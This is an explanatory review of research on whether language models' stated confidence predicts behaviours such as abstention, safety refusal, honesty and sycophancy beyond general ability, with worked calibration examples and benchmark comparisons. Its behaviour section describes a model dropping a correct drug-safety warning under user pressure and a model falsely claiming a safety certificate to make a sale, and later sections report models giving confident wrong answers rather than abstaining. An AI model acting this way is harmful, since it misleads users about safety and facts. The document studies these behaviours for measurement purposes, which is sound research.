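# Does a language model's stated confidence predict its behaviour beyond its ability?

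## What stated confidence is and what it would mean to predict behaviour beyond ability

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. A model can answer a question and then rate how likely its answer is to be correct. This rating, given as a number or a phrase, is its stated confidence, which many papers call verbal or verbalised confidence.

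Researchers first studied stated confidence as a guide to accuracy, since answers a model gives with 95% confidence should be right more often than those it gives with 55%. Some now ask if it also predicts whether a model will skip a question, refuse a harmful request, say what it believes, or abandon a correct answer when a user objects. But ability, meaning the chance of answering correctly, may explain both stated confidence and behaviour. If so, stated confidence would not improve a prediction of behaviour already based on ability.

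### Ways of asking

The simplest way to get a model's stated confidence is to ask for a probability. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) used a common prompt that asks for a best guess and, in the same reply, the probability from 0.0 to 1.0 that the guess is correct. Other papers had models choose from a set of labels. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) used seven, from "very low" to "very high", and converted them to evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) used ten, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability range. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models rate their answers from 1 to 10.

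Models use only a few of the values on whatever confidence scale they are given. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) found that the three most frequent values made up 78% to 92% of responses on the usual 0–100 scale. A model's stated confidence can also change with the wording of the request.

A model can be asked for its confidence before or after it answers. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) uses one prompt in which the model sees only the problem and estimates its chance of solving it without trying, and another in which it also sees its own answer and rates that answer. *CALIBER* (2026) treats the two estimates as different quantities, because the early one concerns the question and the late one concerns a particular answer. A model might usually get integrals right and still have reason to doubt the one it has just done. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports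 that the late estimate predicts correctness better in nearly all settings, though mostly by a modest margin, with the largest gains in mathematics.

Studies also differ in context, the text a model can see when it writes. The model may give its confidence rating in the same reply as its answer, in a separate pass that shows it the earlier answer, or in a new conversation. This separation matters a good deal in studies of behaviour. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked models to predict whether they would refuse a request, with a confidence from 1 to 5, and then gave them the same request in a new conversation. If a model could still see its prediction, it might refuse simply to stay consistent with it.

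Stated confidence even depends on who appears to have written the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six models the same answers, either as the model's own turn in the chat or as the user's. The models stated higher confidence in answers that appeared as their own, by an average of 18 percentage points when they gave percentages and 27 when they chose labels.

### Two measures that do not rely on self-report

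Log-probability confidence comes from the probabilities a model assigns to every possible next token at each step. On a multiple-choice question, it is the probability of the option the model picks. For longer answers, Kim and Kang take the geometric mean of the token probabilities so that answers don't score low just because they are long. Raw confidence values often match accuracy poorly, so Kumaran and colleagues divided the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. They chose the constant that brought confidence closest to accuracy on 1,000 separate questions.

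In a hybrid method called P(True), researchers ask the model whether an answer is correct, as they would to get its stated confidence, but they measure the probability of the token "true" instead of using the model's written answer.

Sampling entropy measures how much a model's answers vary when it gets the same question many times. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, compute the share p(a) of samples that choose each option a, and from these shares the entropy

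H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a).

If all 100 samples pick the same option, the entropy H is 0 bits. An even split between two options gives 1 bit, and an even split among four gives 2 bits. A model can have zero entropy and still be wrong every time, because entropy measures only how consistent its answers are.

The three measures overlap only partly. Kumaran and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between stated and log-probability confidence. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports that stated confidence was almost unrelated to agreement among samples in five small Qwen2.5 models. Results from small, older models may not apply to larger, newer ones. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026), which studied models that grade other models' output, found that stated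 confidence was a better signal than log-probabilities in post-2025 proprietary models.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct, about 90% of those it gives with 90% confidence, and so on. Discrimination, a separate property, means giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Ten invented answers are enough to illustrate the standard measures of both.

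| Answer | Stated confidence | Correct? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | yes | 0.01 |
| 2 | 90% | yes | 0.01 |
| 3 | 90% | yes | 0.01 |
| 4 | 90% | no | 0.81 |
| 5 | 70% | yes | 0.09 |
| 6 | 70% | yes | 0.09 |
| 7 | 70% | no | 0.49 |
| 8 | 50% | yes | 0.25 |
| 9 | 50% | no | 0.25 |
| 10 | 50% | no | 0.25 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence, usually ten of equal width, and averages the gap between mean confidence and the share correct in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. The model got three of four answers right at 90% confidence (a gap of 0.15), two of three at 70% (0.033), and one of three at 50% (0.167). Its ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.033 + 0.3 × 0.167 = 0.12. The model is overconfident because its stated confidence averages 72% but it gets only 60% of answers right.

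Each entry in the last column is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The Brier score is the mean of these entries, 0.226, and a lower score is better. Answer 4, the only confident mistake, contributes more than a third of the total.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Pairing each of six right answers with each of four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 13 pairs and the same confidence in 7, so AUROC = (13 + 3.5) / 24 = 0.69. Assigning confidence at random would give 0.5 on average.

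If the model had stated 60% every time, its ECE would be a perfect 0, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because its confidence would no longer separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Its Brier score would be 0.24, slightly worse than before, because the Brier score combines calibration error with resolution, which measures how far accuracy at each confidence level departs from overall accuracy.

On 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues found that stated confidence, after rescaling, had a lower expected calibration error than agreement among samples (0.037 against 0.070), but only half the resolution and a worse Brier score. The rescaled confidence stayed near the models' overall accuracy of 28%.

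AUROC is more useful than calibration for measuring how well confidence predicts behaviour, because it works with any yes-or-no outcome. The calculation stays the same if we replace "correct" with "abstained" or "gave in". Kumaran (2026) did this for abstention in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Calibration is harder to apply to these outcomes because a model that states 70% confidence has not forecast a 30% chance of refusing.

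### Four behaviours worth predicting

Abstention means declining to answer because the answer may be wrong. Kumaran and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, questions such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. They first gave it four possible answers, then added a fifth option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions and got 69% of the rest right, compared with 64% when it had to answer every question.

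Safety refusal means declining a request because fulfilling it may cause harm. The reply can look like an abstention, but the model may know the answer. One request in Gondil's test was for the chemical ratios in common explosives, and there Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, predicted its own behaviour no better than chance.

Honesty means saying what the model holds to be true, whether or not it is true. Suppose a neutral user asks about a heater, and a model answers that it has no safety certificate. The model is then instructed to sell the heater and tells a customer that the certificate exists. The second answer is dishonest even if a certificate later turns up. A model is still honest when it repeats a common error that it has absorbed.

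Sycophancy means agreeing with a user against the model's own best judgement. Guo and colleagues describe a model that correctly warns against a dangerous drug combination, then approves it because the user insists it is safe. They point out that giving in is observable, but sycophancy is only one explanation for it. A model may also give in because it was unsure from the start.

Warning of any of these would let an operator step in early. Gondil suggests sending a request to a human reviewer when the model has low confidence in its prediction of whether it will refuse. A medical service might double-check answers that a user could easily talk the model out of.

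Stated confidence is attractive for this because it takes little compute to obtain. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model can give the score in the same generation as the answer, whereas Guo and colleagues drew 50 to 100 samples per question to estimate entropy. Stated confidence also requires no access to the model's internal probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

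### The confounding problem

If models that state high confidence are more likely than others to keep their answers when users object, ability alone could explain the correlation. A more capable model gets more answers right, so it has reason to state higher confidence. It is also better able to recognise when an objection is mistaken.

Ability is fairly easy to measure across models because scores on different tests tend to rise and fall together. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a single general factor in the results of 156 models on ten benchmarks, so one capability score can stand in for many tests.

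Ability can confound the relationship between stated confidence and behaviour only if it affects both, and its effect on confidence is less reliable than it seems. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) reports that models' overall confidence tracks their overall performance poorly. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, found an extreme case of this when asking six models to match three handwritten answers to the ages of their writers. Claude Fable 5 got 94% right and stated 67% confidence on average, while DeepSeek V4 got 23% right and stated 88%. Three short texts on one topic cannot show how common such reversals are, but the result shows that the link between ability and confidence should be checked rather than assumed.

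Stated confidence predicts behaviour beyond ability if it still predicts the behaviour across cases where ability is equal. Partial correlation and residual confidence are statistical ways to approximate that comparison. If stated confidence has no predictive value once ability is held equal, it might still serve as a stand-in for ability on questions nobody has graded, but we would learn nothing more from it about how the model is disposed to act.

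### Between models and between questions

The equal-ability comparison can be made at the model level or the question level. A model-level comparison tests whether models with higher average stated confidence behave differently from other models. A question-level comparison tests whether a single model behaves differently on the questions where it states higher confidence. A correlation at one level may not appear at the other.

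Suppose two invented models each answer 100 questions. Model A is 80% accurate and gives in to pushback 10% of the time. It states 100% confidence on half the questions and 80% on the other half, for an average of 90%. Model B is 50% accurate and gives in 30% of the time. It states 80% confidence on half the questions and 60% on the other half, for an average of 70%.

| Stated confidence | Model A gave in | Model B gave in | Pooled data |
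|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 of 50 | none at this level | 10% |
| 80% | 5 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 20% |
| 60% | none at this level | 15 of 50 | 30% |

Within each model, stated confidence is unrelated to giving in. A gives in on one question in ten whether it states 100% or 80%, and B gives in on three in ten at either of its levels. But when the models are pooled, the rate of giving in rises steadily as confidence falls, as the last column shows. The pooled correlation is −0.18, and low confidence identifies the cases of giving in with an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.50 within each model. The pooled relationship reflects only which model was answering. We also can't tell from two models whether B gives in more because of lower ability, different training, or something else.

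A correlation across groups may not hold for the individuals in them. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) traces this warning to the sociologist William S. Robinson, who studied immigration and literacy rates across American states in 1950.

It also appears in research on language models. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) altered one word in a model's written reasoning and measured how far its confidence in its original answer fell. On knowledge questions, the change affected 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. Models depended more on their reasoning in languages where they were less confident, but within a language, their less confident answers depended on it no more than the others did. The study used log-probability confidence rather than stated confidence, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

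Studying one model at a time removes differences between models, but not between questions. A hard question can lower a model's confidence and also make the model easier to sway, so a correlation between confidence and behaviour within one model may still come from ability, which here means the model's chance of getting that particular question right. Anyone claiming that confidence predicts behaviour beyond ability therefore has to specify whether they are comparing models or questions, and control for ability at that level.

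There are two main explanations for the correlations between stated confidence and behaviour. One is that ability explains them, because strong models and easy questions produce both high confidence and the behaviour that goes with it. The other is that stated confidence reflects response style and wording, because each model has numbers it habitually gives and different phrasings of the request produce different numbers. Kumaran defends a third possibility, that stated confidence reflects a model's readiness to commit to an answer more than its estimate of whether the answer is correct. A model set on a wrong answer could then state high confidence in it and also be unlikely to abstain.

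## The view that ability explains the correlation

On this view, a single general ability drives most of what researchers measure across models, including average stated confidence, how often a model gives in to users, and scores on benchmarks (standard tests with fixed questions and scoring). Almost any two of these measures would then be correlated, even if ability were the only thing linking them.

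### One factor behind ten benchmarks

Recent evidence for such an ability is strong. Haznitrama and colleagues found a general factor that explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on benchmarks covering science, programming, long documents and technical support. They used factor analysis, a method for finding a few unseen variables that could produce the correlations among many observed ones. They kept a factor only if it explained more variance than a factor from random data would, and only one met this criterion.

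Each benchmark has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor. The loadings ranged from 0.768 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, to 0.943 for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Squaring a loading gives the share of that benchmark's variance that the factor explains, which is 59% for Humanity's Last Exam and 89% for GPQA Diamond. The 75% is the average of the ten squares. Multiplying two benchmarks' loadings gives the correlation that the factor alone would produce between them, which is 0.63 even for the pair with the lowest loadings.

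Not every test follows the factor, though. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models a version of Raven's matrices, a pattern-completion puzzle from human intelligence testing. When the puzzles were images, the models' scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with their averages on standard benchmarks. Ten models is a small sample, but the result is a reason to check whether a new measure, including stated confidence, follows the factor before assuming that it does.

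### Building a capability score

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked how far benchmarks meant to measure safety were measuring general ability. The title is their word for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. They tested models such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mixtral, so their figures are out of date, but the method is simple and still useful.

1. Put the scores in a matrix B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The main analysis had 26 chat models and twelve benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and Winogrande (common sense).
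2. Rescale each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores doesn't dominate.
3. Find the first principal component, PC₁. This is the set of benchmark weights, scaled to unit length, that produces the greatest differences between models. It captured 70.8% of the variance among the chat models, and 78.3% among 27 base models, which have not had the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot.
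4. Multiply each model's rescaled scores by these weights and add them up. The capability score of model i is (B · PC₁)ᵢ.
5. Score the same models on a safety benchmark, flipping the scale where necessary so that higher means safer, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores. Spearman's method uses only the models' rank orders, so it doesn't assume that safety rises in a straight line with capability.

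A capability score of 0 is average for the group. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, Llama-3 8B 1.10, Falcon 40B 0.54 and Qwen-1.5 0.5B −7.56. Llama-3 8B scored higher than Falcon 40B, a model five times its size, because the score is based on test results, not size.

The next table gives some of the correlations, which Ren and colleagues report as percentages. The last column gives their squares, which show how much of the variation in safety ranks is associated with capability ranks.

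| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability | Shared variance in ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 68% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 66% |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | 45% |
| MACHIAVELLI | ethical conduct in text adventure games | −49.9% | 25% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | withstanding known tricks for getting harmful answers | −31.4% | 10% |

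For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA were more closely correlated with general capability than a typical capability benchmark was with another. Their correlations with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, were nearly the same, at 81.6% for ETHICS and 83.1% for TruthfulQA. These results suggest that the correlations arise because training a bigger model on more text raises nearly all its scores at once, including some labelled "safety".

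A model can pass both ETHICS and TruthfulQA by knowing things. ETHICS tests whether a model recognises a moral consideration, not whether it acts on one, and a model loses marks on TruthfulQA for honest mistakes. MASK, a later benchmark, was designed to measure honesty separately from accuracy. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of knowledge may track capability more closely than tests of what a model tends to do, though they warn against relying on that distinction without checking it by measurement.

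The ability view is weaker for refusals. Capability shared only about a tenth of its variance with resistance to human-written jailbreaks, and the correlations for two automated attacks were −42.8% and −28.4%. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability, which is a large share but well short of "nearly anything".

### Why two calibration measures disagree

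Calibration is the part of *Safetywashing* closest to stated confidence, although Ren and colleagues measured it from the probabilities models assigned to answers, not from confidence they expressed in words. Across chat models on MMLU, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while root mean squared (RMS) calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. For image classifiers, the correlations were 98.5% and 15.2%.

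RMS calibration error resembles the expected calibration error described earlier, except that it squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, then takes the square root. The Brier score contains the same quantity plus something else. If p(c) is the share of answers that are correct at confidence c, then

Brier score = E[(p(c) − c)²] + E[p(c)(1 − p(c))],

where E means the average over all answers. The first term is the RMS calibration error squared. The second, called refinement, doesn't depend on whether the stated probabilities are right. It is large when answers at a given confidence are a mixture of right and wrong, and it shrinks to zero as a model approaches getting everything right.

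Three invented models, each of which always gives the same confidence, show the effect. Lower is better in the last four columns.

| Model | Confidence | Correct | Calibration term | Refinement | Brier score | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Y | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Z | 100% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

X and Y are both perfectly calibrated, but Y has a much worse Brier score because it gets more questions wrong. Z is overconfident but still scores clearly better than Y. Refinement also makes up most of the Brier score in the previous section's example of ten answers (0.208 of 0.226).

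Suppose a researcher comparing models found that those with better Brier scores are less likely to be talked out of correct answers. This could easily reflect the known differences between accurate and inaccurate models, rather than show that good self-assessment makes a model steadier. The problem mostly goes away when comparing methods of getting confidence from a single model, since the model's accuracy then stays much the same.

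The low correlation for RMS calibration error is also uncertain. With 26 models, an observed correlation of 20% is compatible with a true one from about −20% to 55%, and the range is wider still because models from the same family are not independent data points. Even so, the difference from 95.5% is far too large to be chance. RMS calibration error was also 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models, which suggests that training affects calibration separately from ability.

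### What ability would have to explain

The ability view makes a prediction that researchers can check. Write C for a model's average stated confidence, A for its ability and B for some behaviour. If confidence and behaviour are related only through ability, and the relationships are roughly linear, then

r(C, B) = r(C, A) × r(A, B).

Ability can produce a strong correlation between confidence and a behaviour only if it correlates strongly with both. TruthfulQA scores, for example, have a correlation of 0.81 with ability. For a behaviour with that correlation, ability alone would produce a correlation of 0.73 between confidence and the behaviour if confidence had a correlation of 0.9 with ability. If confidence had a correlation of only 0.3 with ability, ability alone would produce a correlation of 0.24. An observed correlation of 0.6 would then need some other explanation, or a better measure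 of ability, since errors in that measure weaken its correlations with both confidence and the behaviour.

The general factor supports only the link from ability to behaviour. The link from ability to stated confidence is doubtful. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* reports that it is weak. If that holds widely, ability cannot explain much of a strong correlation between confidence and behaviour across models, however large the general factor is.

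For prediction, only the size of a correlation matters, not its sign. Sycophancy has a correlation of −66.8% with capability, so knowing a model's capability score helps predict its sycophancy as much as it would if the correlation were +66.8%. Ren and colleagues at one point list this correlation among their "low" ones, which makes sense for their purpose. They wanted to know whether a developer could pass off a more capable model as a safer one, and a benchmark on which capable models do worse can't be used for that.

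The clearest example in Ren and colleagues' results is the WMDP benchmark, which has questions on biological, chemical and cyber threats. They counted correct answers against a model, and the biology section had a correlation of −87.5% with capability. That section still measures ability, and the correlation is negative only because the scoring is reversed.

The sycophancy figure also counts against part of the ability view, which holds that more capable models are both more confident and firmer. On this benchmark, the more capable models of 2024 were more sycophantic, and base models showed almost the same trend, at −65.6%. If confidence had a correlation of 0.5 with ability, the formula would give a correlation of about −0.33 between confidence and resisting sycophancy, so the more confident models would give in more. Because ability can hide a link between confidence and firmness as well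 as create a false one, finding no correlation across models does not rule out a link.

Haznitrama and colleagues' analysis updates the first half of the method with many more models and harder benchmarks, and the general factor looks as strong as it did in 2024. But none of their ten benchmarks tests safety, so the 2024 safety correlations are best treated as describing only the models of that year. We can't infer from the size of the general factor whether a newer, more capable model is more or less sycophantic, because developers can change how they train for a behaviour without changing what their models know.

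The general factor also cannot explain differences between questions, because a model's capability score is the same for every question it answers. The ability view needs separate evidence to explain those differences.

### Similar models, different guessing rates

Abstention provides a more recent test of how far ability explains behaviour. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, runs a benchmark of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, which models answer in their own words without tools. Another model grades each reply as correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted.

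From these grades the firm computes what it calls the hallucination rate:

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

The guessing rate covers only the questions a model failed to get right. It is the share of those on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. Suppose a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right, 10 wrong and 2 partly right, and declines the other 28. Its guessing rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%, although it answered only 10% of all the questions wrongly. Despite the name, a wrong answer need not be a guess, because the model may have learned something false and have no reason to doubt it.

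Leading models differed widely on this measure in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the rates for Google's two Gemini 4 models. The firm published the rate for Claude Opus 5.5 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* in late October, and the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* in November. The effort setting controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers.

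| Model | Developer | Effort setting | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | high | 4% |

Differences in ability are much smaller than these gaps. Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first in October on the firm's Intelligence Index, an average over nine benchmarks, and GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in November. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, on the blog thezvi, that the leading models were tied at 62 points if Claude Fable 5.2, the leader, ran below its maximum setting.

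AA-Omniscience's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Artificial Analysis gives a net score of 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 48 for Claude Opus 5.5. Together with the guessing rates, these scores imply that Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, while Opus got about 65% right and 17% wrong. Opus's slightly higher share of correct answers suggests that it knew slightly more, but it also gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

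These models are not perfectly matched. The Gemini models ran at high effort and the other two at maximum. Accuracy depends partly on willingness to guess, since some guesses turn out right, so Carbon might have come closer to Opus if it had been made to answer every question. The Intelligence Index also depends slightly on guessing, because Artificial Analysis gives 5% of the weight to one minus the hallucination rate. The 48-point gap in that rate between Astra and Carbon is worth only 2.4 points on the Index.

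Older results point the same way, though they come from the benchmark's first version, and the firm warns against comparing scores across versions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's guessing rate at maximum effort had fallen from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. A year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate of 40 models, at 53%, but had a guessing rate of 88%. Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that declined or gave a partial answer on nearly every question it failed to get right. A model can therefore have a low guessing rate either because it recognises which questions it can't answer or because it rarely commits to an answer at all.

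Noticing gaps in one's own knowledge may well be an ability too, but a capability score doesn't measure it. If two models are equally likely to be right but one is better at noticing when it is wrong, "beyond ability" is meant to cover that difference.

None of this shows that stated confidence accounts for the differences, because models taking AA-Omniscience aren't asked how confident they are. Astra might state high confidence in its wrong answers, or it might state low confidence and answer anyway because its training rewarded answering. The guessing rate would be the same in both cases, but stated confidence would help predict abstention only in the first. Some of the data needed to tell the two cases apart may already exist. Models are asked for a confidence score with every answer on HLE-Diamond, another benchmark in the Intelligence Index, but Artificial Analysis reports only how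 many answers were correct. Comparing those confidence scores with guessing rates among models of similar accuracy would directly test whether confidence accounts for the differences.

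## The view that stated confidence reflects response style and wording

Some models state 90% confidence in almost every answer, while others seldom go above 70%. The response-style view holds that stated confidence depends mostly on such habits and on the wording of the prompt, and little on the question. If so, confidence should differ widely between models and between prompts, but hardly at all between easy and hard questions put to the same model. It could still predict behaviour, because a model trained to sound cautious might both state lower confidence and decline more questions than an equally able model trained to sound assured.

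### Confidence stuck at the top of the scale

Small models provide the plainest evidence. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven chat models 524 trivia questions. The models had 3 to 9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The prompt asked for an answer and then a confidence from 0 to 100. Cacioli preregistered the study, recording the predictions and planned analysis before collecting the data. One of the predictions was that the models would state at least 95% confidence on more than 60% of questions. They did so on 91.7% of questions on average, and every model did so on at least 72%.

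Cacioli then applied a validity screen adapted from clinical personality tests, which use such screens to identify invalid answer sheets. Under one of its rules, a model fails if more than 95% of its confidence reports lie on the same side of 50%. All seven models failed, and Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B never stated confidence below 50%.

Stated confidence this uniform can't separate right answers from wrong ones very well. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and states 100% confidence on all but eight. Even if it got all eight of those wrong, its other 22 wrong answers would tie with the right ones. Ties count half, so AUROC is at most (8 + 11) / 30 = 0.63. The seven models' actual values ranged from 0.53 to 0.68.

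Statisticians call this problem range restriction. Stated confidence that is nearly the same on every question can't strongly predict anything that differs between questions, whether that is correctness, abstention or giving in to a user. It could still predict differences between models. If one model always states 95% and another always states 70%, the 25-point difference might go with a difference in how often they abstain, even though neither model's stated confidence can predict which questions it will abstain on.

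A model that nearly always reports top confidence may still be sensitive to difficulty. When Cacioli averaged confidence over the seven models, the average correlated at 0.50 with question difficulty, so the few lower reports tended to fall on harder questions. In the one model trained to reason at length, longer reasoning went with lower confidence, even among questions of similar difficulty.

Cacioli also tried the scale that Kumaran and colleagues had used, with ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Five of the seven models then got fewer than 5% of the questions right, because the instructions for rating confidence disrupted their answering. Cacioli used only one plain prompt for each format and always took the model's most likely output. Other prompts or larger models may produce more varied reports.

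But a large model is not always more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Cacioli's *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) screened 20 models on their decisions to keep or give up their answers. Sixteen passed, with an average correlation of 0.18 between keeping an answer and being right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, then one of Google's leading models, was among the four that failed, with a correlation of −0.001. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was −0.80, which means it mostly kept its wrong answers and gave up its right ones.

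### Confidence as a model's habit

Leading models vary more in their stated confidence, but much of the variation is between models. For example, in Lee's test from October 2026, six models matched three students' handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness with the writers' ages. The 17-year-old wrote in a formal, hedged style and the 45-year-old wrote casually about hockey tickets, so any model that took formal writing as a sign of age would go wrong. The table covers four versions of the task, with confidence on a scale from 0 to 100.

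| Model | Mean confidence | Standard deviation | Correlation with being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 67.7 | 7.0 | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.3 | 5.7 | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.4 | 12.6 | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 73.3 | 8.0 | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 84.6 | 7.6 | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 88.0 | 5.2 | +0.02 |

These figures imply that differences between the models' averages accounted for about 60% of the variance in confidence across some 2,000 answers. Within any one model, correctness accounted for at most 7% of the variance, and three models stated higher confidence, on average, in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

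Range restriction explains some of the weak correlations but not all. If each extra point of DeepSeek's confidence had come with an extra percentage point of accuracy, as in a well-calibrated model, the correlation would still have been just 0.12, because its confidence had a standard deviation of only 5.2 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence varied more, and the same assumption gives a correlation of about 0.27, far above the −0.02 that Lee observed.

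Lee chose the three texts because they defy a stereotype, which makes them a hard test of self-assessment. A model that relies on a misleading cue will be most confident where the cue is strongest, and its answer there will be wrong. The negative correlations may therefore reflect these three texts more than the models' usual behaviour. The choice of texts is a weaker explanation for the differences in average confidence, since all six models were given the same ones.

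A much larger experiment had a similar result. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), six models judged whether they had "perceived" or "imagined" items earlier in a conversation, and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. Over 72,000 trials, the model giving the rating was by far the strongest predictor of confidence. The odds of a higher rating differed 40-fold between the most and least confident models. The most confident was the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, while the 12-billion-parameter version was near the bottom of the range. Accuracy on a trial did not predict confidence once the analysis allowed for the other factors. Accuracy did predict confidence in the paper's first experiment, where the models had to remember only a single trial, so the longer memory task may have weakened the link.

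Stated confidence can predict behaviour at the model level only if it differs stably between models. Lee's data offer weak evidence of such a difference. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the lowest average confidence, refused to match the texts in 15 sessions, sometimes explaining that nobody can reliably infer age from an anonymous sample. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 each averaged over 84% confidence and never refused. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and Sol was also far more accurate than the other two, so ability could explain the difference as easily as style.

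Habits can also attach to particular answers, and then they can look like self-knowledge. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), which tested models that read brain scans, separates the two mathematically. Let q be the share of "yes" answers, μ₁ and μ₀ the mean confidence in "yes" and "no", and a₁ and a₀ the share of each that is correct. The covariance between confidence and correctness is then

q × (covariance within "yes") + (1 − q) × (covariance within "no") + q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(a₁ − a₀).

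Only the covariances within each answer can show that a model distinguishes its mistakes from its successes. The last term comes from the model stating one answer more confidently than the other.

Suppose a model examines 100 patients, 35 of them ill. It answers "no" 50 times, always with 90% confidence, and is right 45 times. It answers "yes" 50 times, always with 70% confidence, and is right 30 times. Its confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.70, although it adds no information beyond the answer. Among the 35 ill patients, every "no" is wrong and every "yes" is right, so the wrong answers all have higher confidence than the right ones and the AUROC is 0.

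### A self-efficacy scale for models

If confidence is a habit, it might show up even when a model has no question to answer. Jackson, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, gave ten models the General Self-Efficacy Scale, a questionnaire about people's belief that they can handle difficulties. Respondents rate ten statements from 1 to 4, including one about always being able to solve hard problems with enough effort. Totals run from 10 to 40, and people average about 30. The models completed it with no task beforehand, and again after three maths problems, three common-sense questions or three texts to summarise.

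Jackson and colleagues gave each model the scale three times under the same conditions, and 95% of the individual ratings were identical all three times. Changing the order of the statements almost never changed a model's total score. Scores differed a good deal between models. Grok 4 scored 31 in every condition and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 18, though both got every maths and common-sense question right.

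The scores did match how the models explained their ratings. Models with high scores wrote assertively and applied human terms to themselves, while those with low scores wrote cautiously and denied having any agency. For example, GPT-5 treated "effort" as its own capacity to work through a problem, while Qwen3-30B wrote that the concept did not apply to it and gave every statement the lowest rating.

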